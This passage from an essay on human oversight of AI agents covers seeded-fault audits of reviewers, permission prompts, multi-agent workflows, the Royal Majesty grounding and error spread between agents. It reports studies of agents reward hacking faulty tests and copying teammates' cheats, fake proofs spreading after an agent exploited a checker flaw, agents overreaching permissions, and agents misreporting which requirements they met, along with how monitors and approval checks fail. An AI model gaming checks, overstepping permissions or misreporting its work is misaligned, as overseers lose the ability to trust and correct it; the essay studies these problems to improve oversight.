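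The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is ambiguous in the same way. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which would mean they had almost stopped telling safe commands from dangerous ones. But if it fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity didn't change, and they had only become more willing to approve commands. To tell which happened, Anthropic would have needed to record how often the testers rejected safe commands at each stage.

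### How much a decision reveals

Another way to measure a reviewer is by how much anyone learns about a case from their decision. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If 1% of cases are bad, most of the answer is known in advance, so finding out whether a given case is bad takes much less than one bit on average:

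−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

A perfect reviewer supplies all 0.081 bits. A reviewer with the trial's 13.6% catch rate and a 3% false-alarm rate supplies far less. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are bad, and this reviewer rejects about 14 of them along with 297 good ones. A rejection raises the chance that a case is bad from 1% to about 4.4%, and an approval lowers it to about 0.9%. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.0793 bits per case, so the reviewer has supplied about 0.0015 of the 0.081 bits, or just under 2%.

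A person who always approves is purely a relay and exercises no judgment, because their decision is the same whether the case is good or bad. A person who rejects cases at random also exercises no judgment, although they change many outcomes. Simple accuracy is a misleading way to rank these people. If 1% of cases are bad, the person who always approves is right 99% of the time, while the reviewer with the trial's figures is right only 96% of the time.

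Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a fuller measure from the same mathematics. It estimates a person's share of the causal responsibility for what a human-machine system does, averaged over many future cases. They applied it to weapons that find and engage targets automatically but require some human involvement. The human share was often low even when the person had major functions, and they concluded that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

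Their model assumes that the characteristics of the person and the machine are fully known and don't change over time. The testers' falling catch rate suggests that a person's characteristics can change within a single session. An auditor using any such measure should therefore calculate it separately for the start and end of a shift. The simple calculation in bits also doesn't account for the cost of an error. A reviewer who supplies 2% of the information may still be worth paying if the cases they stop would have bankrupted the firm.

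### Running the test

An organisation can measure its own reviewers with the following protocol:

1. **Choose the kinds of fault.** Test each one separately. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so an average depends heavily on which faults the tester happens to pick.
2. **Make realistic copies.** Start from real cases and change only what makes them bad. Someone who knows the work should try to tell the copies from real cases before the reviewer sees them.
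3. **Make them harmless.** The software should intercept a seeded case after the reviewer's decision, so that an approved fault never takes effect.
4. **Spread them out.** Place the faults at random, including late in the shift. If reviewers hear about each miss immediately, leave good cases in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.
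5. **Record the outcome as well as the click.** A catch can come too late. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
6. **Count false alarms.** An experienced colleague should recheck a sample of the real cases that the reviewer rejected, and a sample of those the reviewer approved. Airports often lack this figure because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons, such as liquids packed in the wrong place. A log of reasons for each rejection, which the ICO expects organisations to keep, makes the recheck easier.
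7. **Run the automated checks on the same faults.** This gives the reviewer's marginal contribution.
8. **Follow up real faults.** *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect in an AI system's work came to light during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Real defects can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to seed.

The number of seeded faults depends on what the organisation wants to know. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* faults, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

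1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% margin of error on a reviewer's measured catch rate is largest when the rate is 50%, at about 20 percentage points with 25 faults, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. About 100 faults of one kind are therefore enough to tell a reviewer who usually catches them from one who usually doesn't. That is too few to certify a reviewer for dangerous work, since someone who catches all 100 could still miss up to 3% of such faults.

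Ranking colleagues fairly takes more tests, because the differences between them may be small. Buser et al. measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. They recommend at least 0.7 for a first impression and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. At the airport they studied, reliability after *n* tests was close to *n*/(*n* + 54). On average, reaching 0.7 took 125 tests per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. Screeners needed more tests when the tests became too easy. Reaching 0.7 took 93 tests in the first half-year, but 189 in the last, when most screeners were catching nearly all the fakes.

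Marginal contribution takes more seeded faults to estimate than the other measures do. If the automated check stops 89% of seeded faults, as the classifier did, only the remaining 11% can show whether the person adds anything, so getting 100 of those takes about 900 seeded faults. Fewer are needed if evaluators first find out which faults the check misses and seed more of those, but the result is then not the reviewer's overall catch rate.

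At the refund desk, the auditor makes 200 double refunds from old cases, half of them under $500 and half over, and mixes eight a day into the clerk's queue for 25 working days. The payment software holds back any that the clerk approves. Suppose the clerk stops 81 of the large ones and eight of the small ones. Allowing for chance, the true catch rates are probably between 72% and 87% for large refunds and between 4% and 15% for small ones, so the combined rate of 45% describes neither group. The clerk exercises judgment on large refunds and is close to a relay for small ones. The auditor suspected this after watching for an afternoon, but the shop now has a figure to compare with next year's. The shop should keep seeding a few faults after the audit, because a clerk who knows that some of the day's refunds are bad has a reason to look for them.

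## Where people exercise judgment over AI agents

Seeded faults show whether a person exercises judgment at one point in a workflow, such as the refund clerk's screen. But people who work with AI agents also make decisions before the agent starts and after it finishes. A programmer who clicks through every permission prompt may still have thought hard about the agent's plan. Most of the evidence on where people make decisions comes from programmers, who started using agents early.

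### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

*A priori control* means setting limits before giving an agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions and called it the most important asset. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control regardless, and one complained that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes strayed from them.

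In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, discuss it and divide the work into small pieces that can be tested separately. Some developers wrote the crucial lines of code themselves and gave them to the agent as a starting point. One had learned from experience that an agent left alone may make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. It is hard to know how much to spell out. A developer who asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T may get a program that always stops at T, whereas a good programmer would have made the length of the break adjustable.

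*Real-time monitoring*, or watching the agent while it works, was rare. Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about *post hoc review*, checking the agent's work afterwards. How thoroughly they reviewed code depended on what it was for. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know what each line did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing code that one hasn't written is slow, and each correction requires another review because the agent may have changed something else.

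### Four shortcuts

To keep review manageable, the developers took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming the agent had done what it planned. They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. They skimmed summaries, lists of changes and the agent's stated reasons, expecting any problem to stand out. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it all "looked legit".

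Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. But each shortcut makes the developer a relay for a particular kind of fault. A developer who checks only the plan will miss any departure from it, and one who relies on tests will miss whatever they don't cover, like the hidden defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. The developer who shipped the Go feature looked at every line, but may not have known enough Go to recognise a mistake.

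These are 17 people's descriptions of their own habits. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere were bound by confidentiality agreements. The four categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked about each stage of a run in turn. The tasks were also small. On production software, an agent typically ran for a minute or less, so there was little to watch.

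Agents now often work for hours, and developers may have changed their habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The samples and questions differ too much between studies to prove a trend. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

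### Plans and permission prompts

Usage records support this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts.

Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, most of which are routine, and rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for a change. Still, a person reading a plan is in a good position to judge it. They know what they want, which the agent may have misunderstood, and rejecting the plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts their other work, and they have to predict the effects of a technical command, perhaps for the hundredth time that day.

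Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% pre-approve something like every Python program, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

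People can exercise judgment by writing a rule for what an agent may do without asking. A programmer who lets the agent run the project's tests without asking has thought about one kind of command and decided that it is safe, which leaves more attention for the rest. A rule that lets the agent run any Python code doesn't separate safe commands from unsafe ones.

An experiment suggests that people don't write such rules very well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote permission rules in advance with people whom the agent asked each time. Among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for). Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. When the agent did ask the rule-writers for permission,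 they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people asked each time. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger.

### Approving more and interrupting more

A programmer who stops approving individual actions may start watching the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this in records of Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

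Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each of the agent's steps to stepping in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder, however, reported that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interrupting.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. New users can reject an action they dislike at the prompt, so counting only their interruptions understates how often they step in. And if experienced users' turns are longer, they have more time to interrupt each one, so their rate per turn could rise even if they aren't watching more closely.

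People interrupt agents for different reasons, and corrections are the clearest evidence of judgment. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This gives the user a real decision to make, but only when the agent recognises that a choice exists.

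People were less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's interface for outside developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Results can improve even as people intervene less. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

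### One fly for the whole group

An agent can start with a sound goal and reach an acceptable answer but do the work in between wrongly. Passi and Singh describe such a case in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates each fly's average speed and then averages those speeds across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent all of them.

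That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the scientists' tolerance and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer who checked only the output would have approved a method that would have given a wrong result with a less typical fly.

The lead researcher had a much quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as *stance* (on the ground) or *swing* (in the air). The researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong and the labels are worthless. Another plot showed the leg's speed, with a dotted line at the threshold between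 stance and swing, so that the researcher could see both the labeling rule and its result.

This check takes little time, but only someone who knows how flies walk can make it, and it misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one video frame, but the lines still alternate and the plot looks fine.

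Passi and Singh use four components to explain what a person needs in order to oversee an agent:

- **Knowledge** is a realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. In the laboratory, this included knowing that each fly needs its own average.
- **Observation** means being able to see and interpret the steps as well as the answer. The leg plot provides this for one step.
- **Control** means directing the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding a method.
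- **Intervention** means pausing, correcting, undoing or rerunning the work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three components. The scientists could have rerun the fly analysis at any time, but had no reason to until they saw what the agent had done. These components leave out motive, which Sterz and colleagues include in their conditions. The laboratory's scientists ran their tests to find failures, but a busy colleague who just wanted the answer might never have opened the record.

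The scientists could have told the agent in advance to calculate an average for each fly. They debated how much of the method to put into a prompt, and their supervisor worried that a very detailed one would "smuggle a solution" to the agent. In ordinary use, giving the agent the solution is no problem, but working it out takes time. A scientist who spells out every step keeps control of the method but does much of the thinking that the agent was supposed to save.

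### Displays that make review easier

Better software might help people review an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people in each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and shows a list of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants used this display while running several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

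The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The developers who checked plans instead of code also relied on whether the process looked reasonable.

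For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's steps and screenshots, and compared the new design with the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary display | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
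| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts are calculated from the study's published averages. Participants caught errors faster with the new design but did not catch more of them. The two extra correct judgments were good answers that participants no longer rejected. Participants also became more confident about the errors they missed. With 12 participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the effect on confidence could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

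The false confidence may have come partly from the green ticks on the list. The researchers filled in the list by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Like the one-line reason at the refund desk, the list gave the reviewer the agent's version of events, but in a more convincing form.

### One person and many agents

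Late in 2026, several developers described directing teams of agents. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) recalls being "the only connection" between agents, copying a bug report from one conversation into another and trying to remember which agent was changing what. This was relay work, like fujibee's pasting. At the end of August, Groth began giving it to an orchestrator, an agent that starts the others, hands out tasks and reports back. For a while, coloured marks showed Groth which agents had finished work ready for a decision, which needed input and which were stuck.

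Groth still made the decisions after he stopped acting as a relay. But in two weeks, the agents made more changes to one of his apps than he had made in five years, and he now calls himself the bottleneck. At that rate, he probably doesn't look closely at every piece of finished work before deciding on it.

Others describe keeping similar decisions. Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, finished the planning, then had seven agents, one of them a coordinator, build a product in 78 hours. This still took 20 to 24 hours of Zehentleitner's own time. Russo (2026), in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, leads engineers at the video company HeyGen and usually first sees new code when an agent submits it for approval. Russo still reads the changes and checks that the result works.

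More agents also bring more decisions. *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions* (Martinelli, 2026) quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill as saying that running five agents feels more like juggling 50 tasks than five. Martinelli recommends making most of the decisions in a written specification before the agents start. Martinelli sells training in this way of working, but is not the only one to recommend it. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, a director of engineering at Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar shift towards planning and design. These accounts come from enthusiasts describing their own decisions, so they leave out anything the enthusiasts missed.

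In some projects, people decide almost nothing after the start. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

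In August 2026, a team of agents at Anthropic spent eleven days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote everything else and checked one another's intermediate statements. Anthropic says the agents produced about six billion tokens, or fragments of words. One person would need about 150 years of full-time work to read them, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

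Nobody needs to read the proof, because Lean checks it. But Lean can't check whether the one-line statement expresses Fermat's theorem. If it didn't, the agents could have produced a valid proof of something else. People in this project exercised judgment mainly over that statement, which was enough because Lean could reliably check everything that followed against it.

### Has oversight moved earlier or thinned out?

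An optimistic reading of this evidence is that people still oversee agents but do so earlier, by setting goals and limits and arguing about plans. The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this reading, as do the accounts of people who direct many agents. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also gave agents the least freedom in planning, where only 34% allowed them a lot of independence, compared with 53% in testing.

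The pessimistic reading is that people have mostly stopped checking. If they had only moved their checking elsewhere, developers who gave agents more autonomy should have protected themselves in other ways. Wu and colleagues found that these developers were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access, and generally approved actions without close review more often. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, about the same as the 67% among everyone else. Half of all respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

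The survey relies on self-reports, and approving a harmless command without scrutiny is sensible. The permission prompts may also have provided little oversight to begin with, since testers in Anthropic's trial stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those where an automated check had replaced it. Users weren't assigned to these groups at random and a model graded the sessions, but nothing in the figures suggests that removing the prompts made things worse.

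Each reading is right about a different kind of fault. People seem to judge what an agent is supposed to do, and their corrections mostly concern misunderstandings of the task. They now exercise less judgment over how the agent does it. Reviewing a good plan would not have revealed the substituted fly or the estimated ticket price, because both faults arose while the agent was working. A decision made in advance covers such faults only if a person or tool later checks the work against it, as Lean did for the proof. An auditor should therefore seed faults in plans and finished work as well as in permission prompts, since a person may catch a misunderstood goal and miss a bad command, or the reverse.

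The refund clerk never sees a plan. Whoever wrote the first agent's instructions may have decided more about the shop's refunds than the clerk does in a year, so the auditor should interview that person too. If they told the agent to look for earlier refunds on the same order, they made a good judgment about double refunds. But the agent still missed the refund paid last week, and nothing at the clerk's desk compares the agent's proposals with its instructions.

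## Deciding whether the whole system oversees when no single person does

The audit has so far looked for judgment in one person at a time. But on Hutchins's ships the team caught nearly all its errors, often through someone whose job did not include catching them. If the refund desk worked like that, it might not matter much that the clerk approves small refunds without looking. The argument runs as follows:

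1. Oversight means noticing that a system is going wrong and being able to change what happens.
2. A group can notice and correct errors that none of its members was assigned to catch.
3. The people and programs in an AI workflow form such a group.
4. So an AI workflow can be under oversight even if no single person in it oversees it.

The conclusion is compatible with the definition of oversight, which doesn't require one person to do both the noticing and the changing. The ships are good evidence for the claim about groups, but they also show its limits. However many parts a workflow has, it will pass a bad case through unless at least one part responds differently to bad cases than to good ones. On the ship, three bearings came from observers who only read out numbers, and a wrong bearing showed up when the plotter drew the lines. The observers could all be relays as long as someone compared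 their readings.

That comparison worked because each bearing came from a separate sighting. Whether an AI workflow can do the same depends mainly on whether its checks are *independent*, meaning that what defeats one check does not also defeat the others. Anthropic's testers and its classifier were only partly independent, since the testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed.

Adding checks does little for faults in a source that all of them rely on. Suppose a share *s* of all faults lies in that source, where no check can see it, and each check independently misses a share *m* of the other faults. With *k* checks, the share of faults that gets through is

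*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ

If *s* is 5% and *m* is 10%, one check lets through 14.5% of faults, two let through 6.0%, three let through 5.1%, and a hundred would still let through 5%.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US accident report, estimates the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

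The cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, the compass and the speed log, without accounting for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for about a second and added the letters "DR" and "SOL" to its small display. None of the officers noticed, and for the next day and a half the wind and sea carried the ship west of its route.

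The officers checked their position many times during the voyage, but their main checks led back to the same receiver.

| Check | Where its information came from |
|---|---|
| Positions plotted on the chart every hour | The GPS receiver |
| The map displayed on the radar screen | The GPS receiver |
| The captain's visits to the bridge | The chart, the radar map and the officers' reports |
| The autopilot's position alarm | The GPS receiver and the autopilot's own dead reckoning |

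The alarm came closest to being a real cross-check. It was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, explain why it did not sound. The autopilot made its estimate from the compass and the speed log, and regularly reset it to the GPS position. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two devices were doing the same calculation with data from the same instruments, so they agreed. The receiver did mark its data as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer and did not read that mark.

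Other equipment on the bridge could have exposed the error. A receiver for Loran-C, a system that uses radio stations on land, sat next to the GPS receiver. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error that had reached roughly 15 miles by 19:20. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that a difference between two sets of coordinates is hard to interpret unless they are plotted. The depth alarm was set to zero, the setting for harbours, although the ship crossed water shallow enough to trigger it at its normal setting. A log at the back of the bridge, which took its course from the GPS receiver, repeatedly recorded 197 and 000 degrees while the ship was steering about 336.

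People saw signs of the error as well. Early in the evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away. Glare kept him from checking by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again he did nothing.

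The buoys and the lookouts did not depend on GPS, but the officers assumed the GPS was right when they interpreted the sightings. A fishing boat radioed a call to a cruise ship, giving a position that was in fact the *Royal Majesty*'s. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call, but thought it reasonable for him not to answer, since he believed he was about 17 miles away. An independent check can therefore lose its independence when someone interprets the result.

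The officers and the captain also relied on each other. The captain testified that he did not check the GPS or Loran-C himself, partly because his officers had reported both buoys. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the officers may have taken his visits, which produced no corrections, as confirmation that all was well.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training and design, and faulted the second officer for not acting on the warnings. Lützhöft and Dekker object that the officers were rested, experienced professionals who saw nothing that looked like a warning at the time. Their objection is fair for the chirp and the tiny letters, but it does not excuse the second officer for reporting a buoy he had not seen, which deprived the captain of evidence against the position plotted on the chart. Even so, telling officers to be careful would have been a weak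 remedy, because the autopilot could use GPS or Loran-C but was not designed to compare them, and the company's instructions did not require anyone to compare them either.

### When more communication makes a group worse

Better communication would have helped on the *Royal Majesty*. The chief officer did not tell his successor how he had identified the entrance buoy, and nobody told the captain about the lights. But a computer simulation by Hutchins suggests that the members of a group should not always share as much as possible.

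The simulation represents each person as a small network of ideas about what is happening. Ideas that fit together strengthen one another and conflicting ones weaken one another, until the network settles on a single interpretation. The networks can differ in how their ideas are connected, what evidence they receive and their initial bias. Without communication, they tend to settle on different interpretations. Hutchins then lets them communicate and varies how persuasive they are to each other.

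In passages from his book reproduced in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), he reports that each time he restarts the community with greater persuasiveness, the networks settle faster, in groups, on one of the available interpretations and then respond only a little to new evidence. He concludes that a very closely connected group could suffer more from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, than any individual would. When he asks whether real people ever communicate richly enough for this to happen, he answers only "perhaps". He does mention an experiment in which witnesses to a crime described a suspect together. Their descriptions were more complete than individual ones but also contained more wrong details.

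A group can settle on a wrong answer by counting the same clue several times. Suppose two readings of a situation seem equally likely, and someone sees a misleading clue that favours the wrong one by 4 to 1. Two colleagues with no evidence of their own adopt this view and say so. If the group treats the three opinions as separate clues, it puts the odds at 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, in favour of the wrong reading. Later, two sound clues arrive, each favouring the right reading by 4 to 1. Counting each clue once would now favour the right reading by 4 to 1, but the group still favours the wrong one by 4 to 1.

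If the colleagues had waited to speak until they had their own evidence, some might have disagreed. Hutchins found that a community keeps a range of interpretations fairly easily as long as its members differ and don't communicate too much. We can't tell from his simulation how much communication is too much for a real team, because the answer depends on how he built the networks.

### Errors in chains of AI agents

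Agents that work together may read everything their teammates write, and several may run on the same model. The members of such a team communicate a lot but differ little from one another.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested what happens when language models pass a message along. Each message contained twelve invented facts about a job such as moving software to a new system, including who was responsible for what. A model rewrote the whole message six times in a row, in one of five formats, from free prose to a fixed form. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a much smaller one kept between 61% and 82%.

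Zeng then planted an error in the small model's chains. After the third rewrite, a program replaced one person's name with another plausible name, and the message went through three more rewrites. The program could do this in only 164 of 200 chains, because the original name had already disappeared from the rest. Depending on the format, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains. In copies that Zeng left alone, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. The model therefore kept the wrong name about as often as the correct one. The format most likely to lose the wrong name also lost the most information overall.

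Zeng acknowledges that nothing else in the message could have revealed the correct name. The experiment shows why a longer chain isn't safer, since six agents that see only each other's messages have no more evidence about the name than one agent. It doesn't show that models overlook errors they could detect, and it didn't test whether the strong model would pass on the wrong name.

Giving an agent its own evidence does not always stop it from adopting another agent's mistake. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions together with the material needed to answer them. Sometimes a model also saw another model's answer. In 297 of the 2,667 cases (11.1%) where a model could answer correctly by itself, it switched to a wrong answer after seeing the other model's answer. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and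 test. In 77 of the 82 switches that Gong and colleagues examined, the model had adopted the other model's specific mistake.

Neither letting the model answer before it saw the message nor telling it to prioritize its own evidence protected it. Withholding messages would not be a good solution either, because removing a correct message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on the three tests where Gong and colleagues tried this. The main sender was GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. Better senders made fewer errors, but the models that received their messages still copied some of those errors.

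A workflow could keep the benefit of a second model's answer without losing the first. Software could record both answers before either model receives the other's, then hold the case if they differ, even if one model later changes its answer.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report that the test was wrong.

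Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions and see whether the automatic test had accepted them. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The test was at fault for accepting the cheat, and its "accepted" label then led the rest of the team to treat cheating as fine.

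In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, cheated themselves. If the same reviewer also checks their work, it should stop most of these copied cheats. But a reviewer that checks only a sample would face many more cheats than before, partly because agents would copy the ones it had caught and left visible.

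Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No submission carried an "accepted" label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they warned their neighbours about the faulty test, the share rose only to 12%. Both cheating and warnings spread through the links between agents, so cutting those links would have stopped both from spreading.

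In teams where the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them, but 82% did when the warning came after the test had accepted the cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

These results come from programming problems with a deliberately broken test, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about 80% of the agents. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating did not always last, and every agent in the large networks followed the rules on the next problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Including a different model in a team may therefore provide a check that more copies of the same model would not. Opus might do worse elsewhere, though. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Opus model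 copied cheats more often than its rival.

A group of agents that notices cheating but cannot change what happens falls short of oversight. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the problems still open. Without human prompting, other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, but according to Vaid, they had no tools to stop the spread.

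### Teams, computers and responsibility

Some critics reject the idea that a team can notice anything. Graham Button, a researcher at Xerox, praised Hutchins's account of navigation but objected to its treatment of the team as a computer. He argued that the computer is a mistaken model of the mind, and that extending it to groups repeats the mistake. He also thought readers could understand how the sailors did their work without any of the book's talk of computation.

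The argument for system-level oversight can survive this criticism. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, distinguishes the claim that a team computes from the stronger claims that it thinks or acts as an agent. Some philosophers accept only the claim about computation. Oversight requires even less than computation, only that bad cases turn out differently from good ones because of how the group works. An auditor can test this with seeded faults, whether or not the group has a mind.

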